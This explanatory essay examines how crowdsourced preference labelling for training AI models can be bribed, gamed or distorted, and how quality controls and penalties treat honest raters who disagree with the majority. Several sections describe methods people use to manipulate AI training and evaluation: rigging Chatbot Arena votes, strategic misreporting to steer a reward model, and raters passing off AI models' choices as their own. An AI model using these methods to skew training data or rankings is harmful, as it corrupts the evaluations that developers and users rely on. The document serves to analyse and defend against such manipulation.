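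Deposits increase the bribe an attacker must promise, although the attacker still pays nothing if the attack succeeds. If raters earn 50 cents for matching the majority and lose a $12 deposit for disagreeing with it, the bribe must exceed $12.50. With five raters per pair, at most two can be in the minority, so an attacker who targets 1,000 pairs must show that they could pay about $25,000, compared with about $1,000 without deposits. Buterin describes a version that puts more of the deposit at risk when the vote is close.

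Buterin considers two other defenses and finds a flaw in each. The first lets the next round of voting decide who deserved a reward in this round, so that an attacker has to corrupt every future round. But an attacker willing to pay for one distant round gives voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to go along. The second has honest voters deliberately split their votes, so that the truth narrowly wins and some of them collect the bribe. This plan fails because each voter would earn more by always taking the bribe.

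*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* explores what could happen if a rival makes a counteroffer. Suppose a defender promises $1.20 to anyone who picks A if B wins. Picking B then no longer pays more in both rows, because raters do best by being in the minority. Neither side can count on winning for free, but the defender has to notice the bribe in time and have the money to match it.

A large crowd isn't necessarily harder to bribe. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, which studies cryptocurrency miners, argues that small participants can be cheaper to bribe because each one barely changes the outcome and bears little of the resulting harm. A rater who labels 500 pairs out of a million is in the same position. Buterin acknowledges that such systems may still work in practice because many people are honest even when it costs them money. Raters who have already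 read both responses may simply report what they think.

### Voters with large stakes

Weighting votes by stake removes the benefit of fake accounts, since dividing $1,000 among ten accounts leaves the total unchanged. It also lets one rich voter control the consensus without a group. If nine validators stake $100 each and a tenth stakes $1,000, the tenth holds 53% of the stake and decides every verdict, so it can never lose a deposit for disagreeing with the result. If the penalty is 25%, the other nine lose $25 each when they all disagree with the tenth, which increases the tenth's share of the next vote.

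A platform could weight votes by the square root of the stake. The large holder, with $1,000 staked, then has about 32 votes, and the nine small holders, with $100 each, have 90 in total. But if the large holder splits the $1,000 equally among ten accounts, they have 100 votes in total and the large holder wins again. A rule that favors small holders therefore needs identity checks, which stake-weighting was supposed to make unnecessary. The platform could instead cap each person's stake, but that would also require identity checks.

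Raters can also gain influence through the way a platform fills its panels. TRUST assigns auditors by stake and expertise, so someone with a larger stake may get more seats even if every seat has one vote.

### Copied labels and AI answers

Raters can also agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the responses. If they can see earlier labels, the easiest way to match the majority is to copy them. When 70% of raters prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, five independent raters give the less popular response a majority 16% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the less popular response wins unanimously 30% of the time, because all five labels reflect one rater's opinion.

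*Commit-reveal* voting, the method behind the encoded verdicts in Sapien's protocol, prevents this. Each rater first submits a scrambled version of their label, called a hash, and reveals the label only after everyone has submitted. The hash has to include a random secret as well as the label, because there are only two possible labels and anyone could otherwise hash both to see which one matches. A private company can get the same result by hiding labels until the panel is finished.

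Hiding votes doesn't stop raters from voting for an answer they agreed on beforehand. On a public blockchain, the reveal stage may help a briber, because it proves how each rater voted. Raters can also show their secret to a partner before the reveal stage.

Hiding votes also doesn't help if raters give the pair to the same AI model and submit its choice. Their labels are then as coordinated as if they had conspired, though they never need to talk to each other. Suppose 40% of raters do this on a 70/30 pair and the model picks the less popular response. That response then gets 58% of the votes on average and wins a majority on a panel of five 65% of the time.

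Paying raters for agreement leads more of them to use the model. In this example, a rater who uses the model matches a randomly chosen peer 58% of the time, and an honest rater only 47%. If the model picks the popular response, the figures are 82% and 63%. In both cases, the rater who uses the model earns more and saves the time it takes to read.

A preference label is a single click, so it contains no text to check for signs of AI writing. The platform can instead look for labels that arrive too fast, or for raters who agree with a particular model much more often than other people do. Checking agreement is most informative on pairs where people and models usually differ, but an honest rater whose taste resembles the model's would fail the test. Raters who use AI will probably also do well on gold questions and self-consistency checks. The developer then pays human wages for AI preferences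 it could have bought directly for much less.

### One rater who wants to steer the model

A single rater who wants to influence the model may not need partners or extra accounts. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who report whatever preferences will bring the trained model's behavior closest to what they want. They call a training method *strategyproof* if no rater can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. They prove their results for a mathematical model in which each rater's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features and the goal is to maximize total reward across raters.

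One of their examples has two raters and two possible behaviors for the model. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Behavior A has 0.5 units of each, and behavior B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The first rater values only detail, and the second values only warmth.

| Reported value | Behavior A | Behavior B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second rater, honest | 0.50 | 0 |
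| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First rater, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer chooses A, which is worth 0.50 to the first rater. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, when they are actually indifferent to it, the developer chooses B, which is worth 0.75 to the first rater and nothing to the second.

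The damage can be far larger. Suppose ten raters each value A at 0.99, and an eleventh values only B, at 0.01. B also has a feature that nobody cares about. If raters can report a strength of up to 10, the eleventh can claim to value that feature at 10, which outweighs the others' combined 9.9. The model then chooses B, for a total value of 0.01 instead of 9.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that estimates each rater's reward function separately and adds them up. An ordinary reward model that pools all the labels would still favor A here, because the eleventh rater supplies only one label in eleven.

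Training methods that remove the incentive to misreport, called strategyproof methods, can also produce worse outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method can do k times worse than the best outcome. Their proof turns an election into a training problem, with one possible model behavior for each candidate, so a strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible winners is a dictatorship, which always follows one fixed voter. A rule that only ever chooses between two fixed candidates can also be strategyproof, but it may ignore a third that everyone prefers.

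Suppose one of ten raters is the dictator and values behavior A at 1 and behavior B at almost 1. The other nine value A at almost nothing and B at 1. The method has to choose A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth almost 10. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't fix this problem. Ten raters might each have a different favorite that the others value at almost nothing, while all ten value the same second choice at almost 1. A random dictator always picks their own favorite, worth about 1 in total, instead of the second choice, worth almost 10.

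These are worst cases, and the proposed compromise, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, rules them out with further assumptions. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, then takes the median across raters for each feature. Because the labels leave some uncertainty, it scores each behavior under all the medians that fit the data reasonably well and picks the behavior whose worst score is highest.

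Using the median removes the benefit of exaggerating. If five raters' values for warmth are −0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the median is 0.4 and the average is 0.3. If the last rater claims 10 instead of 0.9, the average rises to 2.12 but the median stays at 0.4.

Raters can still gain a little by misreporting, because the method has to estimate their values from a limited number of labels. The limit on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per rater, so four times as many labels cut it in half. The limit on how far the result falls short of the best outcome is roughly proportional to

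$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of labels from each. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, the platform needs four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total.

The method also assumes that the developer can set every feature independently, but real responses involve trade-offs. More detail, for example, usually means less brevity. The convergence result also requires the median to be close to the average in a large crowd, which isn't true when preferences are lopsided. If 60% of people dislike warmth slightly, at −0.1, and 40% like it strongly, at 1, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many raters take part.

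A reputation score based on agreement doesn't remove a rater's motive to steer the model. Suppose a rater cares about one political topic that comes up in 2% of pairs, and people split 70/30 on each of those pairs. If the rater reverses their honest label on all of them, their overall agreement with the majority of five other raters falls by only about half a percentage point. A rater who wants to influence that topic would accept the loss. Members of a larger group with the same politics may lose nothing, because they form the majority on some panels.

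### Votes on a public leaderboard

Companies have a commercial reason to manipulate votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), because its rankings are widely watched. The site combines its visitors' votes using the same kind of formula that reward models use.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated how far false votes could move a model in the ranking. In an idealized test that served as an upper bound, the attacker knew which models had written each pair of answers. False votes raised six fairly small target models by an average of six places.

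With 20,000 votes, an attacker who voted falsely only when the target model appeared raised it about four places, while one who voted strategically on every pair raised it about ten. Votes on pairs without the target can help it because ratings are relative. A false vote that makes a rival lose to a third model lowers the rival's rating. A site that looks for cheating only in the votes on one model would therefore miss many of the false votes.

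Arena hides the models' names until a visitor has voted, so an attacker first has to guess which model wrote an answer, either from its style or by asking it. A site can also require accounts, limit how often each one votes, and exclude accounts whose votes look very unusual. If the limit were 20 votes a day, casting 20,000 votes would take 100 accounts ten days. That would hinder a prankster, but it would be a small expense for a company that expects a better ranking to bring in customers. Excluding unusual voters is riskier, because some people sincerely prefer a model that most visitors dislike.

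### Agreement across opposed groups

Most of these attacks succeed by adding votes to one side. Community Notes, which the social network X uses to attach context to posts, makes this harder by requiring support from people who usually disagree. It estimates each contributor's viewpoint from their past ratings and shows a note only if the note gets more support than the contributors' viewpoints alone would explain.

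Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to another, and both camps rate two notes. The first note has the support of 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller one. The second has the support of 70% of each camp. A simple vote favors the first note, 74% to 70%. If the two camps count equally, the second note wins, 70% to 50%. Adding thousands of accounts to the larger camp would then barely help the first note, since it already has nearly all the support it can get there.

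An attacker would do better to join the smaller camp. If that camp has 200 honest members, 250 fake accounts could raise its support for the first note from 10% to 60%. The fake accounts would need a history of voting like that camp's members. Building one takes time, but an AI model could do it with little effort. Identity checks are therefore still necessary, especially for small groups.

Requiring agreement across groups doesn't help if people in both camps use the same AI model to answer, because their labels would then agree and the system would reward them as consensus. The rule also suits preference labels less well than factual notes. People disagree on many pairs of responses because of length or tone, and these disagreements don't follow stable camps. A developer who keeps only the labels that all groups support will also learn little about the questions on which the groups differ.

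## What penalties do to honest disagreement

A rater who reads both responses carefully can still fail a platform's checks, through bad luck or because they hold unpopular opinions. More checks protect the unlucky rater but make things worse for the one with unpopular opinions, because a longer record shows more clearly that this rater differs from the majority.

### The error rates of a simple cutoff

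Suppose a platform compares each rater with the majority on 20 pairs and removes anyone who matches on fewer than 13. The table shows how often the platform would remove three kinds of rater, both with 20 pairs and with more pairs at the same 65% cutoff, assuming the checks are independent.

| Rater | Matches the majority | Removed, 20 checks | Removed, 100 checks | Removed, 400 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
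| Honest, common views | 75% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Honest, minority views | 60% | 58% | 82% | 98% |
| Guesser | 50% | 87% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

With 20 checks, either honest rater can score above or below the cutoff by chance. As the number of checks grows, each rater's score settles near their true rate, which is above the cutoff for the first rater and below it for the second.

In a crowd of 700 raters with common views, 200 with minority views and 100 guessers, a platform that removed people after 20 checks would remove about 188 honest raters. If it waited until 100 checks, it would remove about 171, but 164 of them would hold minority views. The share of honest raters with minority views would then fall from 22% to 5%.

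Lowering the cutoff to 55% helps if the platform also checks many pairs. With 400 checks, it would remove 2% of these minority raters and 97% of guessers, compared with 24% and 59% with 20 checks. But no cutoff helps an honest rater who disagrees with the majority on more than half the pairs, because that rater scores below the guesser.

Repeated reviews also increase the risk that an honest rater will fail one. If the platform runs the original 20-pair test every month, an honest rater with common views has only a 34% chance of passing every test for ten months.

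### What filters remove in practice

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets from real raters. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters after allowing for chance. CrowdTruth also scores agreement but discounts disagreement on ambiguous items, and MACE estimates how often each rater gives the "true" answer instead of spamming. In the first dataset, 123 people judged 350 items for harmful language. In the second, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their opinions and experiences of the work. The people who collected the data had already used attention checks and other evidence to mark 15% of participants in the first dataset and 19% in the second as spammers.

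On the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE classified raters most accurately when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4%. On the opinion survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters by these methods, because beyond that the average labels move away from those of the genuine raters. Most spammers would then stay, since removing 4% of 123 people removes about five, leaving at least 14 of the 19 spammers.

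The filters worked poorly partly because they are designed on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers looked much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. In a test with artificial spammers who always chose the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to detect them. A fine for disagreement would therefore cost this kind of spammer little, while someone who reads carefully and holds unusual views would pay it often.

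The spammer labels are judgments, and some may be wrong. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets, but only two met their requirements, which included keeping the spammers' answers. There is therefore little other evidence of this kind.

### Filtering by consistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't express a preference. They studied two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored AI responses, and in *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people judged how harmful 150 prompts are.

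They first looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) differed by that much. For PRISM, they report 20% in the main results and 55% in an appendix that draws on a much larger pool of pairs, so the true rate is unclear. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words.

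To study the effect of filtering, they used a different measure. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median of this ratio. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers also repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts.

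That figure is hard to trace. An appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent raters vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do. If all 150 prompts were in the test, 17 reversals would be 11%, and only the two counts combined would be about 19%. The filter also excluded half the raters.

The result still shows that a platform's choice of which raters to trust can change the conclusions drawn from the data, especially with small panels. The more consistent raters were stricter, but PluriHarms has no independent standard of harm, so it can't show whether they were right.

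The ratio can also penalize careful judgment. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about self-harm, three from people who want to help a friend and two that ask for methods. A rater who scores them 10, 15, 20, 85 and 90 has a variance of about 1,270. If random sets of this rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, the ratio is 1.3, which counts as highly inconsistent. A rater with the same baseline who never noticed the difference between the prompts might score all five between 75 and 85, for a ratio near zero.

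Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves reward models. Both datasets also use scores for single items, and people may be more consistent when they compare two responses side by side.

### Disagreement as information

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that developers lose information when they reduce several people's labels to one answer. She uses "human label variation" for differences that arise because an item is ambiguous, people's views differ or more than one answer is reasonable. She excludes errors, such as slips of attention, and says that telling them apart from human label variation is an important open challenge.

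*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. If that is right, a platform that fined raters for every disagreement would issue more than three-quarters of its fines for something other than pure error.

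*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to use disagreement among raters. The system learns to predict how each rater would label a new item. A developer then chooses a jury, for example six men and six women with a certain mix of backgrounds, and the system predicts its verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for judging toxic comments, the juries' verdicts differed on 14% of items from those of the crowd that had labeled the original dataset. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as that crowd and 31.5 times as many non-binary members.

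The study shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the moderators' verdicts were better. If a platform has already removed most raters with minority views, the developer loses much of that choice, because there are few labels from those raters with which to model a juror.

The opposing argument is that respect for disagreement can excuse bad data. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that reflects personal beliefs from disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, and recommends fixing the second kind. Ghafouri and colleagues go further, arguing that if someone has no real opinion about a greeting, a personalized model of their scores preserves nothing of value.

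Raters can also disagree because they read the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Penalizing either would be unfair, since both are attentive and consistent. The platform would do better to explain what it means by "helpful".

### Separating opinion from carelessness

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a label as the result of both what a rater believes the right answer is and how reliably they express that belief. A fair penalty would depend only on reliability. Platforms can try to isolate reliability by comparing a rater's answers with those of similar people or with the rater's own earlier answers.

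*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) takes the first approach. Its statistical model allows each group of raters to have its own correct answer to each item. It assumes that raters give their group's answer when paying attention and otherwise spam, each in their own pattern. The model estimates the groups' answers and each rater's reliability at the same time.

In simulations with 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, NUTMEG's estimates of reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. The correlation was 0.58 for MACE, which assumes a single correct answer. NUTMEG was still less accurate about the smaller group's opinions than the larger group's. With five labels per item and random assignment, about a third of items would have no label from the smaller group.

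The method needs to know who belongs to which group, and raters may not say. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reports a survey of American Mechanical Turk workers in which 52% said that questions about age led them to answer untruthfully, and about 42% said the same of gender. A platform could group raters by their past labels instead, but then colluders who always agree with each other could form their own group and earn excellent scores. Someone with unusual opinions for their group would still look unreliable.

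Liu and colleagues propose scoring raters on how consistently they answer repeated pairs, which avoids the need for groups. If the rule requires at least 13 matches in 20, a rater who repeats their own answers 75% of the time has a 10% chance of being removed, however unpopular their views. Scoring consistency may also spread the penalties more evenly across kinds of people. In PluriHarms, traits such as education and experience of toxic content helped explain who disagreed about which prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. Consistency scores would still miss the spammers in Fleisig and colleagues' data who gave nearly the same answer every time.

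### How raters respond to the threat of rejection

Rejections on Mechanical Turk seem rare. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) found that requesters had rejected only 0.6% of about one million tasks with a recorded decision. But workers who fear a rejection can return the task and forgo pay, which may help explain the low rate. If so, the threat of rejection also leads to unpaid work that the rejection rate doesn't count.

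Workers also avoid tasks that seem risky. *Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 437 comments about rejection from a discussion of Amazon's 2012 terms. Many workers accepted that careless work deserved rejection. They avoided unfamiliar requesters and chose tasks with clear, concrete criteria to protect themselves from unfair rejections. Preference labels often lack such criteria, so a harsh penalty could drive away the cautious workers a platform wants to keep.

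Higher pay doesn't necessarily overcome this. *Out the Window* (2019) offered $5 for a video task that took 15–20 minutes and received only about 50 videos in the first week. It received hundreds a week after people on workers' review sites confirmed that the researchers acted in good faith. An approval rate counts long and short tasks equally, so a worker who spends 20 minutes on one task risks a rejection for a single approval, while 20 one-minute tasks could bring 20 approvals.

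Other workers stay and learn to satisfy the check. In Huang and colleagues' survey of Mechanical Turk workers, 22.4% said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. When a task had a minimum time, 41.5% did other things until that time had passed. About 36% said a requester's approval rate affected whether they started a task, and 40% said it affected how much effort they put in. The survey accepted only workers with approval rates of at least 97%, so it missed many of the workers most hurt by rejections.

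For preference labels, the easiest way to pass an agreement check is to give the answer the majority is likely to give. In the first example, a rater with minority views who learns to predict the majority 75% of the time cuts their risk of removal from 58% to 10%. The evidence that raters do this is less direct than the evidence that they avoid risky tasks, but the incentive is strong. As more raters conform, recorded disagreement shrinks and the remaining dissenters look even less reliable.

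Starting again after a mistaken removal can take a long time. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes the hidden work of building the record that requesters demand. If a requester demands 2,500 approved tasks and each takes a minute, a new worker needs about 42 hours to qualify.

All of these studies concern Mechanical Turk, and the most recent is from 2023. Raters who compare AI responses through a specialist vendor may have better pay or clearer instructions, so the percentages may not apply to them.

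### Appeals

Under the terms that McInnis and colleagues studied, a requester could refuse to pay for a task, keep the work and ignore the worker's questions. Amazon stayed out of the dispute. Some rejections came from faulty tasks, and one worker reported a rejection for skipping a translation section that didn't exist. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) describes requesters who reject work in bulk when they dislike the results, which lowers the approval scores of good and bad workers alike.

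Appeals can correct such mistakes, but mostly for people who know to complain. In *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020), the researchers described a validation task as "practice", which confused some workers. They let workers who contacted them complete the task and have the rejection reversed, but those who said nothing presumably kept the rejection on their record.

McInnis and colleagues suggest returning rejected work for repair and letting workers bring disputes as a group. A group complaint is useful evidence that a task is faulty, because a faulty task usually affects many people. A labeling platform could look for the same pattern without waiting for complaints. If many raters with good records fail the same gold question, the question is probably bad, and the platform can cancel every penalty it caused.

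Worker reviews can also put pressure on requesters. *Operating an Employer Reputation System* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) describes lessons from running Turkopticon, a site where workers rate the people who hire them. *Boomerang* proposes showing each worker how often a requester rejects workers with ratings similar to their own, since the requester's overall rejection rate could hide unfair treatment of a few good workers.

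An appeal over a preference label is harder to decide, because the rater has no fact to point to. A written explanation is weak evidence, since participants in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made. A platform could instead give a second, independent test to everyone who fails the first. With the 13-of-20 cutoff, this would lower the removal rate for honest raters with common views from 10% to 1%. But it would still remove 34% of those with minority views, and it would let a quarter of guessers stay. Raters with minority views need a different kind of test, because repeating this one only corrects for bad luck.

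### Who can afford a deposit

When raters who fail a test also lose a deposit, holding unpopular opinions costs them money. If the platform keeps $12 from anyone who matches on fewer than 13 of 20 pairs, an honest rater with common views loses an average of $1.22 per test, while an equally careful rater with minority views loses $7.01.

Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that the median Mechanical Turk worker earned $1.77 an hour. At that wage, a worker would need nearly seven hours to earn the $12 deposit and about 153 hours to earn the $270 deposit from the earlier batch example. At $15 an hour, the same deposits would take 48 minutes and 18 hours.

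People with other income can absorb a loss more easily. Of the workers in McInnis and colleagues' discussion, 57% had full-time jobs elsewhere, but a worker in the *Tactical Patterns* study wrote that Mechanical Turk was their only income and that they couldn't afford even one rejection. A deposit would probably drive out people in that position first, however carefully they read, and the developer would train its model on the preferences of those with money to spare.

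## Comparison with standard quality control

Buyers of labels were testing raters, training them and asking several of them the same question long before anyone proposed deposits. These methods select good raters and correct bad labels, whereas bonuses and stakes are meant to change how raters behave. A buyer who pays for several labels per item can also use them to identify which raters make the most errors, without paying for a separate check.

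### Recruitment, training and instructions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which people labeled quotes about vaccination, is an example of ordinary recruitment. It hired people through Prolific at $12 an hour and accepted only those with approval rates of at least 95% and some college education. Its test questions were four examples on which people had agreed very strongly. Someone who guesses on four yes-or-no questions gets them all right one time in 16, so even a short test can remove most guessers.

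An entry test shows how well people can rate when they know they are being checked. A careless rater may read closely during the test and guess afterward. Influence-seeking and adversarial raters should pass easily, because they are willing to read closely.

Some buyers keep testing annotators after hiring them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a preference dataset from Meta whose annotators first went through a training phase. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in that phase, and the researchers removed anyone who failed two or more. They also grouped annotators into queues of 500 people from one country and language, and held each queue back until it had passed at least 85% of its tests.

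Suppose each person took ten tests. A careful annotator who fails 5% of them by accident would have a 9% chance of removal, and a guesser would have a 1% chance of staying. The rule for queues is much looser. If nobody had yet been removed, a queue could reach 85% even if 22% of its members were guessers. But the rule gives the vendor a reason to supply better people, since a queue that fails can't start the main work.

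Training and instructions help attentive raters who have misunderstood the task, but penalties don't. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested this on preference labels by having the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also had guidelines and AI-written notes on what a good answer to that prompt should do. For the third, they could also use search engines and leading AI models.

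The researchers used each set of labels to improve an existing reward model. The notes and guidelines raised its score by 1.1 points, and the full set of tools raised it by 3.2. Reward models trained on the three sets before the test had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smaller gain is modest, but the larger one is hard to attribute to chance differences between the sets. Some of the larger gain may have come from annotators passing on the AI models' preferences.

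### Several labels for the same item

If three raters answer a factual question independently and each is right with probability a, the majority is right with probability

$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$$

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second covers the three ways in which exactly one is wrong.

| Accuracy of one rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
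| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 95.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |

Adding raters brings smaller and smaller gains. *Collective intelligence of random small crowds* cites a 1978 study by Hogarth in which groups gained little beyond 8–12 members.

A majority vote of three raters who are each 70% accurate is more accurate than a single rater whom incentives have raised to 75%, but it costs more in labels. At 50 cents a label, the vote costs $1.50 per item, while the single rater costs 50 cents plus whatever the incentive costs.

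This comparison favors repeated labels too much if the buyer is training a model, because a model can learn from many imperfect labels. When errors are random, the number of labeled items needed to learn a weak pattern is roughly proportional to 1/(2a − 1)², where a is label accuracy. Suppose a buyer needs 1,000 items labeled by majority vote among three 70%-accurate raters, which takes 3,000 labels. The model could learn the same pattern from about 2,020 items with one 70%-accurate label each, or from about 1,290 items if each label were 75% accurate. If new items are cheap, labeling more items once is therefore better than labeling fewer items repeatedly.

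By the same rule, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% makes each label worth about 56% more, so the buyer could spend up to 28 cents on incentives for a 50-cent label. Repeated labels make more sense when each answer has to be right, as in a test set, or when the buyer wants to compare raters.

A buyer can also save labor by filtering the responses first, so that people label only the ones that remain, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*.

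### Why majorities work better for facts

*Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describes a pharmaceutical company that wanted to keep its advertisements off web pages about swine flu. A page either discusses swine flu or it doesn't, so a rater who disagrees with four others has probably made a mistake. When raters choose the better of two responses, however, disagreement may only reflect different tastes.

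A majority vote also hides how divided raters are. If 70% of raters prefer one of two responses, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 0.85 between the responses' scores. A majority of five raters picks the more popular response 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.64. A reward model trained on majority votes would therefore learn a gap nearly twice the true one, which developers can avoid by keeping all five labels.

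High agreement can mean that raters are accurate or that they have similar tastes. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of a sample of 300 preference pairs, above the 60–75% that the paper gives for comparison. Two raters would agree about that often if each were right 89% of the time on a factual question, or if they honestly reported their tastes on pairs where 89% of people prefer the same response.

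A vote also cannot show whether anybody had a preference, because five people with no opinion still produce a majority. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should therefore ask whether the labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

Even on factual questions, majority voting doesn't correct mistakes that most raters share. Suppose raters are 95% accurate on four-fifths of the items, but a misleading detail lowers their accuracy to 20% on the rest. Each rater is right 80% of the time overall, and a majority of three is right 81.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% if their errors were independent. A majority of five is right only 81.1% of the time, because extra raters make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer on the misleading items.

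AI raters are especially likely to share mistakes. In *TaP*, AI models agreed with each other on more than 90% of pairs, more often than people did. Using three such models may be little better than using one, and the same is true of three people who consult the same model.

People also come to share errors when they can see each other's answers. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) describes a 2011 experiment in which Lorenz and colleagues asked groups general knowledge questions. When members could see others' estimates, the groups became less accurate and the members more confident. According to the paper's title, self-serving incentives can increase this conformity.

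### Dawid and Skene's method

A simple majority gives every rater an equal vote. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to give reliable raters more weight when nobody knows the right answers. It estimates the answers and the raters' error rates together:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out how often each rater was right.
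3. Use these accuracy rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, now with probabilities instead of firm guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contains a factual error. All three agree on ten questions. On the other ten, Ana is outvoted twice, Ben three times and Cal five times. If the majority is always right, Ana's accuracy is 90%, Ben's is 85% and Cal's is 75%.

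The next step looks again at the two questions on which Ana stood alone. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the odds that Ana was right are

$$\frac{0.90/0.10}{(0.85/0.15)\times(0.75/0.25)} = \frac{9}{17}$$

This is a probability of about 35%. Ana now gets partial credit on these questions, while Ben and Cal lose some credit. Ben and Cal's lower accuracy then makes Ana's answers more credible in the next round.

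| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Cal's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 85% | 75% | 35% |
| Second | 89% | 82% | 70% | 43% |
| Final | 93% | 79% | 67% | 64% |

The method chooses Ana's answer even when Ben and Cal both disagree with her. Ana agrees with Ben on 15 questions and with Cal on 13, but Ben and Cal agree on only 12. If the raters' errors are independent, the best explanation is that Ana is the most accurate. Twenty questions are too few to be confident of this, and a real project would use far more.

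The example gives each rater a single accuracy rate. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible true answer, so it can identify a rater who answers "yes" to nearly everything.

The method still depends on annotators making independent errors. If Ben and Cal took the same shortcut, they would often agree, and the method would rate them above Ana. On preference labels, it would treat an honest minority view as an error.

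### Crowd-BT

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues published in 2013, applies a similar idea to comparisons. It starts with the Bradley-Terry probability p that people prefer the first response, then gives each rater k a reliability q:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ picks the first response}) = q_k\,p + (1-q_k)(1-p)$$

When the two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, p is 0.73. A rater with a reliability of 0.9 picks the first response 68% of the time, a guesser with 0.5 picks it half the time, and a saboteur with 0.1 picks it 32% of the time. The method fits the response scores and reliabilities to all the labels.

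Crowd-BT's reliability model is another form of the coin-flipping model. A rater who attends to 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest has a reliability of 0.8. But Crowd-BT also allows reliabilities below one half, and it then treats each of the rater's labels as evidence for the opposite choice, so a lone saboteur who reverses every judgment still supplies useful data.

Crowd-BT may treat an honest rater with unpopular tastes the same way. If this rater prefers the less popular response on most pairs, Crowd-BT will estimate their reliability as below one half and count their labels as evidence for the responses they rejected.

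Crowd-BT needs overlapping comparisons. If most raters prefer A to B and B to C, a label that prefers C to A looks suspicious. But many preference datasets have two responses and one label for each prompt, so there is nothing to check that label against. A buyer would have to pay for more responses or more labels, or use a reward model to apply information from one prompt to another.

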